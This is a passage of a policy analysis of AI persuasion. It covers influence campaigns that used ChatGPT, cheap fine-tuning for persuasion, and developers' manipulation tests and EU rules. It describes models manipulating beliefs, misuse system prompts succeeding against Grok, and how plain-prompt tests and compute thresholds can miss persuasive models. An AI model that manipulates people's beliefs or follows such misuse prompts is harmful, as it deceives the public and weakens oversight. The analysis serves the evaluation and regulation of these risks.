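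The social networks would still have had signals such as the locations of page managers or many accounts created in the same week. The published text was less useful. In at least two cases, operators removed the long dashes typical of ChatGPT, once leaving a garbled sentence. A text detector might still have flagged the articles, but it couldn't have identified who was behind them.

The Chinese case shows that OpenAI may miss much of an influence campaign. In October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to another of the user's reports, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two open-weight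 models. OpenAI could not confirm this, and it's unclear whether anyone had fine-tuned the models.

OpenAI learned of these models only because the user came back to ChatGPT. Its reports therefore show that prompting is common among operators who use ChatGPT, but not how many others fine-tune open models.

### Reach depended mostly on the accounts

In the Rybar case, one prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether AI wrote the text. The tweets weren't identical, so this is not a controlled comparison. But even a prompt that makes a text 27 percent more persuasive can't make up for a 2,600-fold difference in views.

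The Chinese user also reported little engagement. One unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3 percent, received more than 300 shares or comments. The user also described fake obituaries, forged court documents and threats to dissidents, which can do serious harm without persuading the public.

ChatGPT also played only a small part in the campaign for the supposed institute. It wrote posts promoting the institute's website, but the site consisted largely of other people's research. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies, some under the wrong author's name.

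None of this measures attitude change. A high rating on the Breakout Scale means that a message spread, but a message can reach millions of people without changing their minds.

### Skill, data and cost

A small fine-tuning run now costs so little that the price would stop few people. Chang and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single A40, a data-center graphics card, and no run took more than four hours. If the card rented for a dollar an hour, each run would cost at most four dollars.

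| Method | Data | Computing | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | None | Same as an ordinary chat | Writing clear instructions |
| Small fine-tuning run | About 1,000 example arguments | One graphics card for up to four hours | Preparing data and running training software |
| Re-ranking, as in Britain | 56,283 conversations with measured opinions | Training a scorer, then writing 12 to 20 candidates for every reply | Running large surveys, training a model and building the chat software |

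Data on what changes people's minds is much more expensive. At the British average of nine minutes per conversation, the scorer's data took about 8,400 hours of participants' time, which would cost roughly £84,000 at £10 an hour. Chang and colleagues avoided this expense by using Anthropic's public dataset, but they didn't need a model that was good at persuading.

Some influence operations could easily afford fine-tuning as well as prompting. A user in the Rybar case asked ChatGPT to edit plans for campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. The Chinese user mentioned 300 operators in one province.

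### Tests with plain prompts can miss a lot

Tests that use only plain prompts can underestimate how persuasive a model is. A developer who didn't think to ask the model for evidence would have missed about a third of GPT-4.5's persuasive effect in Britain. Outsiders can also find a better prompt months after a model's release, when its test results are already public.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company tests for severe risks, warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company put into testing for it. Google DeepMind assesses a new model before release and again when a later version has meaningful new abilities. A better prompt doesn't create a new version, so the company would have to learn of it by monitoring how people use the model.

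### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by the framework. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory and uses a lower alert threshold, which is meant to warn it before a model reaches the higher one.

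To test for this, the company uses the same kind of tactics prompt and flip cards as in its manipulation experiments. This is a stronger test than using a plain prompt, but the model tested has not been fine-tuned for persuasion. That matters most if the weights leak, because anyone who has them may be able to remove the safeguards, according to the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changing beliefs, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If 30 percent of people changed their beliefs after reading the cards, this ratio would mean that about 61 percent did after talking with the model:

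odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 3.6 = 1.54, so share = 1.54 / (1 + 1.54) = 0.61

According to the card, this is below the alert threshold, but Google DeepMind doesn't give the threshold's value there, so readers can't tell how far below it 3.6 is.

Google reported no new manipulation test for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026. It relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro because it had found no meaningful new abilities in the areas its framework covers. That is reasonable for a generally weaker model, but persuasiveness can change between releases of the same model, as it did with GPT-4o.

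An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the framework's 2026 version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders. King announced in March 2026 that Google DeepMind was publishing all the materials needed to run its manipulation experiments with human participants, so outsiders can at least repeat those tests.

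### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI used to rate its models' persuasiveness before release, as one of four risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. It dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Since then it has relied on its guidelines for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations like those described above.

This approach depends on OpenAI seeing how people use its models. OpenAI can do this with ChatGPT, but not with the open-weight gpt-oss models it released in August 2025, which anyone can run privately. Investigations also start only after someone has begun to misuse a model, whereas a test before release can lead a developer to delay the model or strengthen its safeguards.

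xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes a manipulation test without human participants. In a game called MakeMeSay, the model has 15 turns to get another model to say a secret word without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of games against a small Grok model, and the older Grok 4 won 13 percent.

xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it did badly at such a simple game. But steering a model towards a word has little to do with changing a person's opinion, which even the older Grok-3 could do in the British experiments. A low score in MakeMeSay is therefore weak evidence that a model can't persuade.

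The card's general misuse tests are more relevant to prompting. System prompts that encouraged misuse succeeded 32 percent of the time with Grok 4.20, up from 20 percent with Grok 4.1. xAI attributes the increase to the model following system prompts more closely. This could also make persuasion prompts more effective, although xAI didn't test that.

### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

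- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban covers selling, supplying and using such a system, however someone made it manipulative. A company could therefore break the law by prompting an unmodified chatbot to frighten customers into a ruinous investment, just as it could by using a fine-tuned model. The Act's duties for professional users don't apply to individuals who use a chatbot for purely personal purposes.

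Most of the persuasion in the experiments probably wouldn't meet these conditions. An accurate argument for a policy isn't manipulative in this sense, and moving someone 10 points on an opinion scale isn't the same as causing them to make a harmful decision. The tactics prompt in Google DeepMind's finance experiments comes closer to meeting the conditions, but the funds were fictional.

Chang and colleagues point out that the ban covers effects as well as aims. It might therefore apply to a fine-tuned model that manipulates people without being instructed to. The Act's introductory text supports this to some extent, since it doesn't require an intention to cause significant harm. But unless the techniques are subliminal, they still have to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, and lawyers could disagree about what "purposefully" means for behaviour that a model learned in training.

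A separate rule requires chatbots to tell people that they are talking with an AI unless this is obvious. The rule applies to both prompted and fine-tuned chatbots, but people don't learn from this disclosure that the chatbot has instructions to persuade them.

### The code of practice and the compute threshold

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. Every company that signs this chapter must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

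The code also addresses the problem of weak prompts by requiring signatories to test their models with methods as strong as those realistically available to people who misuse them, including better prompts and fine-tuning. It places this duty on developers and has no obligations for people who write persuasive prompts.

OpenAI signed the code, so it has committed to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. Signatories report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office, which may therefore see results that don't appear in a public system card.

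Someone who modifies another company's model can become its provider under the Act, with duties such as documenting the model and its training data. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Prompting involves no training, so it cannot cross this threshold.

Small fine-tuning runs don't come close either. A common estimate of training compute is six calculations per weight for each piece of text. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, and its developer trained it on up to 18 trillion pieces of text, so the threshold is roughly

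(6 × 7.6 × 10⁹ × 1.8 × 10¹³) / 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ calculations

An A40 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ of these calculations per second. Even at full speed for four hours, it would do

1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 14,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ calculations

This is less than one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. A company could therefore train a small model to persuade without taking on a provider's duties for it, although the ban in Article 5 would still apply to how the company used the model.
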